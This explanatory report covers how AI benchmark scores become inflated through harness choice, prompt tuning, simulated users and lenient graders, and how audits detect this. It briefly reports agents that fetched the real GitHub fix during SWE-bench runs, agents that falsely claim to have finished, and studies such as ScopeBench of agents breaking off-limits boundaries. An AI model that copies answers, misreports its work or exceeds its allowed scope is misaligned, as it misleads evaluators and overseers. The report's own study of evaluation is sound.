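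Worked examples are harder to defend when they come from the test itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) relays a finding that some of the worked examples loaded by an official τ-bench agent overlap with the test's airline tasks. The agent may therefore have seen how to solve a task before attempting it.

A question can also contain its own answer. Perez and colleagues used a version of their factual test that leaves out items such as "The Apple Watch was created by", which a model can complete by repeating "Apple".

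The answer choices in a multiple-choice test help a model even on questions it couldn't otherwise answer. If a model can answer 60% of the questions without the choices and picks at random among four options on the rest, it will score 70% on average. It may do better by ruling out implausible options. Users who ask the same questions in conversation rarely provide four options, one of which is certain to be right.

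The harness can supply answers as well. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran agents on SWE-bench Verified with web access. DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the actual fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

### A harness that suits one model

Many comparisons between models also compare their harnesses (or "scaffolds"). *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) observes that leaderboards for coding agents rank entries by model name, while the harness is often undisclosed or chosen to maximise each entry's score. If a developer tests its own model in a harness refined over months and its rivals' models in a generic one, the results will exaggerate its model's lead even if every score is accurate.

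Published differences between harnesses can be large. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and suggest that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its own models.

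A much larger difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
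|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

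OpenAI had already argued that generic harnesses understate its models' ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features. OpenAI attributed the lower score to the official harness discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation.

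Whether 99.9% is inflated therefore depends on the use. It is a fair result for Astra in a product that keeps its reasoning, though slightly high because it is the best of six scores that average 98.3%. It is misleading when compared with scores from the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in a sentence that doesn't name a harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW and many others then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. That comparison shows a gap of 92 points, but the gap is 55 points when both models use the standard harness.

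### How much of a harness difference is chance?

Most comparisons between harnesses use only one run of each, so a higher score could come from a better harness or a lucky run. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing only the agent's strategy moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on 15 shopping tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet without changing anything, its score moved by 13 points.

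Liu and Han compared the effect of switching harnesses with the variation between such reruns. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code and two open harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as running one harness twice. Switching the model changed 26%. They ran four of the models on the other tasks, and eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, so Anthropic's own harness gave it no visible advantage there.

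A single run can also mislead. With one DeepSeek model, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

But some harness effects were real, and their direction depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with a Qwen model, but 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks with a DeepSeek model. OpenCode probably scored lower with Qwen because of how it handled long responses. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed.

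Many of the largest gaps seem to occur because one harness doesn't give the model something it needs, such as its earlier reasoning or enough room to finish a response. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. In such cases, the lower score is the faulty one, and inflation arises only when someone compares a model in a working harness with a rival in a faulty one. Between competent harnesses, differences on current coding tests look much smaller than the earlier figures suggest, which may be partly because SWE-bench Verified has become easy. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which uses mini-SWE-agent for every listed model, the top seven models score between 95% and 97%, so a better harness could raise their scores only slightly.

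Other kinds of task may be more sensitive. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how well different harnesses agree in ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The estimate is 0.85 for the hard version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, the test on live websites. The second estimate is quite uncertain, with a range from almost 0 to 0.58. Using one harness for every model can still be unfair. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, found that the same harness helped some models and hurt others.

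### The case that fixed prompts understate ability

A single fixed prompt may also give too low a score. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's public evaluation framework. They compared HELM's usual prompt with four alternatives. For two of these, they used software to search for better instructions or worked examples, using data separate from the test questions.

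Accuracy was 6 points higher on average with each model's best method than with HELM's prompt, and rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, for example, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but with each model's best method, o3 Mini scored 78.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6%.

Aali and colleagues picked the best method by its test score, which raises the selection problem again, but selection explains little of the average gain. Asking every model to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 66.2%, and the more elaborate searches added only another 0.1 points. The gain may be smaller for today's models, many of which reason without being told to. The only reasoning model in the study, o3 Mini, gained 2.3 points.

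Another objection is that models are less sensitive to wording than the early studies suggested, because crude scoring created some of the variation. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts in *Flaw or Artifact?*. One of the tests was ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 by the probability it assigned to each option, its accuracy on this test had a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts. When the model wrote out its answer and a grader compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

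Grading errors are unlikely to explain why the prompts' scores were so similar. A grader with many errors does shrink real differences between prompts, but its verdicts would have to be almost unrelated to the truth to shrink this one so much, and Hua and colleagues found that the grader's verdicts closely matched people's. A careful rule-based scorer for mathematics gave similarly stable results. However, the models were small or are now old, and stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. When people judged the answers, all 12 prompts led to the same result, right or wrong, on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

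When testing for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator has good reason to want the best achievable score instead of a typical one. If the question is whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, a low score from a poor prompt is falsely reassuring, because an attacker can keep looking for a better prompt. But a company that wants to release the model benefits from a low score on such a test, so it has less reason to put effort into the prompt than it does on other capability tests.

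This justifies searching hard for a good prompt, but the winning prompt still needs to be tested on new tasks so that luck isn't counted as ability. The exception is an attacker who can make many attempts at one target and see which succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. For this kind of attacker, the evaluator should report the share of tasks that the model solves within ten attempts, and label it as a ten-attempt score.

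### How to calibrate a task prompt

The most important step is to choose the prompt using tasks that don't count towards the reported score. The office developer could compare prompts on 300 of the 1,000 tasks, choose the best one, and report its score on the other 700. At a success rate of 60%, this would only widen the margin of error from about 3.0 to 3.6 points either way. But if the developer sees the result, rewrites the prompt and tests it on the same 700 tasks, the chance gain returns because those tasks are now being used to choose the prompt.

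Zhang and colleagues propose a more elaborate version for evaluators who want to use all their reporting tasks. After the search ends, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a separate pool of tasks many times. Each time, the evaluator uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, then averages the results over all the splits. In the paper's main experiments, the weights depend only slightly on the scores. A prompt that scores 70% gets 10% more weight than one that scores 60%. The result is close to the shortlist's average, so an evaluator who intends to use only the winning prompt would need weights that favor high-scoring prompts more strongly.

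A held-out set removes luck, but it doesn't make a comparison between models fair. A fair comparison requires the same tuning effort for every model. Aali and colleagues, for example, applied the same methods with the same number of trials to all six models. Equal effort can't fully correct for differences in training, because developers may have trained a model to use a particular harness. Liu and Han cite evidence that models trained on one harness's records can lose up to 29 points in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* therefore recommends testing the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change.

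Epoch AI recommends choosing the harness according to the question. A standard one is usually enough to compare models, while measuring the best that current systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. An evaluator can also check that a harness works by reproducing a known result. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, first reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own harness. A match suggests that nothing in the setup is holding the model back, but the check will also reproduce any inflation in the developer's figure.

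The evaluator should publish the headline score with the median and range over several reasonable prompt wordings. For harnesses, Liu and Han recommend reporting a rerun of the same setup next to every difference, so that readers can see how much the score varies when nothing has changed. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both of its harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 and labels each one.

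## Do simulated users make agents look better than they are with real people?

A capable model playing the user usually makes an agent look better than it is with real people. Most general-purpose models tested as users gave an agent a higher success rate than people did, by up to 14 points in the most direct comparison. Weaker models can make agents look worse, and the size of the error depends on which people the simulated users are compared with.

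### How the simulated customer sets the difficulty

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a simulated-user prompt that describes one customer. Seshadri and colleagues reproduce a retail prompt for a customer called Yusuf Rossi. He wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. The prompt adds that he is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

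The agent has to learn all of this from the conversation. If the simulated customer states both exchanges and the fallback in the first message, the agent only has to look up the products and follow the shop's rules. If the customer just says that the keyboard is wrong, the agent also has to find out what the customer wants instead and whether they need anything else. Both conversations should end with the same database entry, so the scoring rule treats them as the same task.

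Simulated and real customers also react differently to mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe an airline task in which the agent opened the wrong booking. The person playing the customer bluntly rejected it and repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking it meant, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had opened.

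### 31 simulators and 451 people

Zhou and colleagues compared real and simulated customers, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The 451 participants held three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, and 31 models played the customer in the same tasks.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. With 495 human conversations, the margin of error on the human figure is only about four points either way, so chance can't explain the largest differences.

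Agents succeeded less often with each of four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters than they did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor instruction-following, not greater realism. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. When a simulator garbles its request, it causes failures unrelated to the agent's ability.

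The general-purpose models followed their instructions but didn't talk like customers. The table compares GPT-4o's messages with those of the participants.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| change approach or propose an alternative | 19.1% | 8.4% |

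These counts are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns. In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. Playing the customer, GPT-4o finished in three turns, writing full sentences that confirmed the item, the order and the refund method. The person needed eight turns, mostly sent fragments such as a name followed by a postcode, and gave information only when the agent asked.

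Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". That is a plausible explanation of the higher success rates, but the main experiment doesn't test it, because the simulators differ from people in many ways and nobody varied those differences one at a time.

Simulated users can also inflate satisfaction ratings. After each conversation, participants rated the agent in a survey, and Zhou and colleagues had models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average for the models, rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. This is the same problem as a lenient grader, but limited to how pleasant the service felt, since GPT-5.1 was slightly harsher than participants on whether the agent had completed the task.

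The 63.6% comes from τ-bench's scoring rule, not from the participants' own judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that the rule is too strict. Some participants may also have believed an agent that wrongly claimed to have finished. Either way, the same rule scored conversations with people and with simulators, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the success rates themselves.

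### Errors that cancel in the overall score

The overall score can hide a simulator's errors, so Seshadri and colleagues use the measure introduced earlier, which averages the gaps in success rates across levels of task difficulty. If h is the success rate with people at a given level, s is the rate with simulated users, and w is that level's share of the human conversations, then:

gap = w1·|h1 − s1| + w2·|h2 − s2| + … 

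The bars make each difference positive. Suppose the office agent's developer checks its simulated colleagues against real ones and gets these results.

| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with simulated colleagues | Success with real colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 30% | −20 |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 45% | +15 |
| Easy | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Overall | 100% | 54% | 54% | 0 |

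The overall score is not inflated, but the gap is 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 points. The errors cancel only because of this mix of tasks. In a department where 10% of the tasks are hard, 70% medium and 20% easy, the same simulator would overstate the agent's success by 8.5 points. The gap is also an upper limit on the overall error, since cancelling can only reduce that error.

Something close to this happened in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six success levels from 0% to 100%. This selection set the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks at 50%. When participants in the United States played the customer, GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall inflation was therefore only 4.8 points, but the gap was 15.1 points.

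The two largest errors were in opposite directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers. It succeeded with people 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. If the six levels of simulated success had about equal weight, the simulated users must have overstated success at the other four by about ten points on average.

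The understatement on the hardest tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same five runs were used to measure the simulated success rates and to sort the tasks into levels. If the agent's true success rate on a task with simulated users is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which puts the task in the 0% group. Any success with people then counts as an understatement. Similarly, any failure with people on a task in the 100% group counts as an overstatement. When the researchers added a short instruction about politeness to the prompt and reran the simulation, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, which suggests that the levels were unstable. Chance in the sorting doesn't easily explain the 21-point error at the 60% level, but that level contains only three tasks.

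Zhou and colleagues use a version of the measure that largely avoids this problem. They define a task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so chance results from one simulator barely affect how tasks are grouped. They also compute the gap between separate groups of human participants, which is 0.081, or 8.1 points. Chance differences can't cancel in this measure, so even a perfect simulator would have a gap above zero, and a gap near 0.08 is about the best result that can be detected with this test.

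Some simulators came close to that without talking much like people. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 0.086, though its reactions to problems were among the least human of the 31 simulators. GPT-5.1 had the most human reactions but a larger gap, 0.172. These results suggest that unrealistic manners are not the main cause of inflated scores.

### Which people are the reference?

Seshadri and colleagues recruited two groups in the United States, white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The simulated success rate of 50% is therefore not inflated for the first group, but it is 10.6 points too high for the second. The gap between the groups was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 Black participants were in that age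 range. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Which model plays the customer matters about as much. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Upgrading only the simulator would therefore make the agent appear about nine points better.

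These studies may exaggerate the inflation, because their participants were acting. A real customer knows what they ordered, but a participant has to read it from a script and can misread it. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. Real customers make mistakes too, and a company measuring how often customers get what they came for should count those failures. It should exclude failures caused only by misreading a script, but neither study can separate the two.

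Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by using GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and discarding those where the participant didn't follow the role or didn't answer the survey properly. That probably removed some failures that no real customer would have caused. It may also have removed some realistic carelessness, in which case the agent's true success rate with the public is below 63.6%.

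### Can a better prompt fix the simulator?

The simplest way to calibrate a simulated user is to tell it to behave more like a person, but the results so far are mixed. Zhou and colleagues used what they had learned from the human conversations to write a prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 of the same tasks, the simulator moved closer to human behavior by being less polite and putting a smaller share of what it had to say into its first messages. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and showed less emotion than before. The gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

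Seshadri and colleagues added one instruction telling the simulated user to use polite phrases sparingly. The agent's success rate with simulated users fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, closer to the overall rate with US participants. The gap between simulated and real users shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a name and city from a particular country reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. Some of these changes are probably noise, because there were only 18 tasks and the difficulty levels were unstable.

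### Training a simulator on human conversations

Another approach is to train a model to play the user. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) first trained small Qwen models to predict what the human would write next in 21 million examples from existing conversations. They then used 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they rewarded the models for showing 13 kinds of realistic behaviour at suitable moments, such as keeping a preference unstated, adding requirements late or not answering a question.

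The table gives the resulting gaps on τ-bench. Osim-8B is an earlier model trained to simulate users.

| Simulated customer | Gap in success rates |
|---|---|
| MIMESIS, 9 billion parameters | 0.069 |
| Osim-8B | 0.135 |
| MIMESIS, 4 billion parameters | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.208 |
| Between groups of people | 0.081 |

The larger MIMESIS model therefore matches people as closely as groups of people match one another. Since the gap limits the overall error, the model can have raised or lowered the agent's success rate by no more than 6.9 points. Phan and colleagues don't list τ-bench among the training tasks, so this is a test on new tasks, although the training did include customer-service scenarios from another dataset.

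However, the comparison may be seriously flawed because it may not have held the agent fixed. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with real users 63.6% of the time, exactly the figure that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. The other human reference values in the two papers also match. Phan and colleagues may therefore have reused the earlier human conversations but run the simulators with a newer agent. If so, part of the apparent inflation when GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5 plays the customer would be a real improvement in the agent, and a simulator that produced a 63.6% success rate with the newer agent would be making the tasks too hard.

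The errors are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. With the three leading commercial models as customers, the agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time, which is 18.8 to 20.8 points above the human figure. Those overall errors equal the models' gaps, which can happen only if success was never understated at any difficulty level. A stronger agent would produce that pattern, but so would a customer who makes every task easier.

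### Generating personas from real users

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, generate a persona for the simulating model's prompt and leave the model itself unchanged. They trained their system, CUE, on about 170,000 conversations labeled with how each user differed from typical simulators and from other people. CUE turns a real or newly sampled user profile into written instructions and adds a few example messages from similar users. Its training used no information about whether an agent had succeeded.

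They tested it on tau2-bench against 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues, again with GPT-5.2 as the agent. With human users, the agent's success rate on these tasks was 61%. The next table shows how far the success rate with simulated users was from 61%, in either direction, when the personas didn't come from the person being compared. RealUserSim is an earlier method that extracts personas from real conversations.

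| Model playing the customer | No persona | CUE | RealUserSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 32 points | 35 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points | 31 points |

The ordinary prompt with no persona was the most accurate with Llama and about as accurate as CUE with GPT-5.4 Mini. CUE clearly helped only with Gemini. Personas can make a simulated customer sound more human and still distort the result, for instance by making the customer fail more often. With Gemini, the share of failures that were the customer's fault differed from the share with human customers by 63 percentage points using RealUserSim, 12 points without a persona, and 6 points using CUE.

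Kantharuban and Mueller also applied CUE, without retraining it, to a test in which people write documents with an assistant's help. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulated user, the quality scores of simulated and real users' documents differed by an average of 2.2 points out of 10 with CUE and 5.8 with RealUserSim. Scores for two people given the same task differed by 0.9 to 1.5 points. This shows that CUE transfers to new tasks better than RealUserSim, but the comparison doesn't include a prompt without a persona, which had been the stronger competitor on customer service.

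All the τ-bench comparisons with people use a single agent. Zhou and colleagues reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but didn't test it with people. We therefore don't know whether simulated users change the ranking of agents or raise all their scores by about the same amount. They could well change the ranking, because a customer who volunteers missing details helps an agent that rarely asks for them much more than one that is good at drawing them out.

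## How can inflation be detected?

An evaluator has to compare a score with evidence that the suspect prompt did not produce, because the score alone doesn't show whether it is inflated. The strongest test is to have people label a sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts, because this measures the grader's inflation directly. Evaluators can also give the grader outputs they know to be failures, change one prompt while keeping everything else the same, or compare the score with an outcome that doesn't depend on the grader, such as a database entry. Each of these usually reveals only part of the error.

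### Blind labels on passes and failures

The office managers would label a random sample of the agent's results without seeing the grader's verdicts, because a manager who sees "pass" next to a plausible letter may look less hard for mistakes. The developer would then compare the managers' labels with the verdicts and count false passes and false rejections separately, since the inflation is the difference between them.

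The sample has to include results that the grader passed, because those contain all the false passes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A review of only the rejected conversations would have missed all of these defects. The defect count can't be converted into a corrected pass rate, because one defect can affect several conversations.

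Reading the outputs can also show why the errors occur. The coffee company's grader flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check didn't use the grader's output and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The grading prompt also offered only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), so the grader labeled 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations as brand voice.

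*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a related problem in grading students' mathematics. In two of its examples, the grader identified the student's main error but still gave a higher mark than the experts did. Better error detection would not fix either problem.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

Evaluators often summarise an audit by how often the grader agreed with people, but this rate hides the direction of the errors. Suppose three graders each judge 100 outputs, half of which people marked correct, and each grader agrees with people on 90. The first grader's ten errors all accept wrong outputs, so it reports a score of 60%. The second grader's errors all reject correct outputs, so it reports 40%. The third makes five errors of each kind and reports 50%, the same score people gave. Evaluators can detect inflation by counting the two kinds of error separately.

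| Grader | False passes | False rejections | Reported score | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 0 | 70% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Strict | 0 | 20 | 30% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 0.6 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if the raters kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently. The lenient grader passes 70% of outputs and people pass 50%, so Pe is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The strict grader has the same kappa, even though its reported score is 40 points lower.

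*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts with people's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.74. But 10.8% of all verdicts were false rejections and only 0.9% were false passes, so the grader passed 62.1% of the answers, while people passed 72.0%. A reader could not have told from the agreement rate or kappa that the grader's score was too low.

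Kappa is still useful when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 96 of 100 outputs are good and the grader passes everything, it agrees with people 96% of the time but has a kappa of zero. But a few disagreements about the rare verdict can then dominate the result. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation but just below zero for two rare kinds, despite high raw agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement with two coefficients that are less sensitive to imbalance. Those coefficients don't show direction either, so an audit should always publish the four counts.

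### How many outputs to check

If reviewers check 100 real failures and find that the grader passed 20, the estimated false-pass rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The margin is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured rate and n is the number of failures checked. The margin shrinks to about 4 points with 400 failures and grows to about 16 with 25.

Here, n is the number of failed outputs in the sample, not the sample size. A random sample of 100 of the office agent's results would contain about 40 failures. With 40 failures and a true false-pass rate of 30% for the grader, the margin of error would be 14 percentage points. The managers would have to label about 250 results to find 100 failures, and more if the agent failed less often.

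The inflation itself is easier to estimate because every labelled result contributes to the estimate. With 100 random results, the developer would expect to measure the nine points of inflation to within about seven points, and with 300 to within about four. So 100 labels are usually enough to show that this grader is too lenient, but not to distinguish mild inflation from severe.

If reviewers find no errors in n checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, if they find no false passes among 30 failures, the false-pass rate could still be as high as about 10%.

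### How the sampling rule changes the answer

The choice of outputs to review can change whether a grader appears too strict or too lenient. The office grader accepted 690 results, including 120 false passes, and rejected 310, including 30 good ones. Managers who checked only the rejected results would find about 10% were good and might conclude the grader was too strict. If they checked only the accepted results, they would find 17% were failures and conclude it was too lenient.

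Splitting the sample evenly between accepted and rejected results reveals both kinds of error, but the raw error rates are wrong. The 50 accepted results would include about 41 successes and 9 failures, and the 50 rejected results would include about 5 successes and 45 failures. The grader would appear to have a specificity of about 84% (45 of 54 failures rejected) instead of 70%, because the sample contains too few accepted results and therefore too few false passes. To correct this, the developer counts each accepted result in the sample as 690/50 results and each rejected one as 310/50.

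*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) shows how much a sample taken mostly from rejections can differ from a broader one. The pipeline turns questions into SQL database queries, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each query matched its question. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which GPT-4o-mini had rejected. An outside annotator who saw neither their labels nor any model's verdict agreed with them on 95.7%.

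| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful queries | 44 | 148 | 192 |
| Unfaithful queries | 6 | 36 | 42 |

The grader's kappa was 0.04 on this sample, almost no better than chance, but 0.42 on a further 200 queries. The low figure reflects the grader's performance on cases it had mostly rejected, and is a poor guide to its usual performance. Other graders also did better on the second sample, with Qwen3.6-27B, for example, rising from 0.72 to 0.94.

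Liu and colleagues describe the 200 queries as a uniform random sample, but they also report that Qwen flagged 60 of them (30%), compared with only about 15% of the 1,248 queries in the wider pool. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap, so the sample probably contains too many doubtful queries, and 0.42 may not be a good estimate for everyday use either. In the first sample, though, most of the grader's errors were false rejections, so the grader made the pipeline look worse than it was on those queries.

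*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used an evenly split sample and reweighted it. ScopeBench gives agents 30 security-testing tasks and tells them which systems or actions are off limits. Each task hides a code that the agent can obtain only by breaking those limits, so submitting the code proves a violation. Agents submitted the code in 227 of 1,440 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the other 1,213 runs for violations and flagged 331.

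A security expert labelled 100 of those runs without knowing which model had produced them or what the grader had decided.

| | Flagged by the grader | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the benchmark | 331 | 882 |
| Runs in the audit | 50 | 50 |
| Violations the expert found | 36 | 0 |
| Violations implied for the benchmark | 238 | 0 |

The audit contained 64 runs without a violation, and the grader cleared 50 of them, or 78%. But unflagged runs were much more common in the benchmark than in the audit. After reweighting to correct for this, the grader cleared 90.5% of the runs without a violation. The grader's violation rate was 14 points too high in the audit (50% against 36%), but only about 8 points too high in the full set of graded runs (27% against 20%).

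The grader therefore made the agents look less obedient than they were. When Caldwell and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the limits rose from 70.0% to 77.4%.

The audit found no missed violations in 50 unflagged runs, but up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain them. That would be around 53 runs in the benchmark, and the grader would then have caught only about 82% of violations. The audit also relied on one expert, and experts often disagree on these cases. Five annotators were unanimous on only 68 of an earlier set of 100 runs. On that set, the grader cleared only 65% of the runs that the majority considered acceptable, and eight of its nine errors were on runs that one or two annotators had also marked as violations.

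An audit of a grader's accuracy on one agent may not apply to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a grader's error rates can depend on the conversations and actions it reads, and recommends auditing a random sample in which every output has a known chance of selection. The researchers have not yet tested their full protocol on real agent evaluations with live graders, but the earlier examples of graders making different errors on different models support the claim about error rates.

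If evaluators know each output's probability of being selected for review, they can also focus on outputs that are likely to contain errors. Advani found that a simple word-frequency classifier uncovered four to eight times as many false successes as the best grader for the same amount of human review. Reviewers could check more of the outputs that such a classifier flags, then reweight the results so that the audit doesn't exaggerate the inflation.

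### Giving the grader known failures

An evaluator can also give the grader an empty file, invented data or the right answer to a different question. These don't need expert labels because the evaluator designed them to fail.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* applies this test to ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scorer gave an empty submission 0.648 out of 1 because the accompanying report was in order. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. Correct records submitted with a report that contradicted them scored 0.398 lower. The scorer graded the agent's report of its work and never compared the records with the true ones.

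Replacing a model grader with fixed rules doesn't guarantee accurate scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that τ-bench's rule-based scorer passes an agent that does nothing on 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks. In some tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and leave the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

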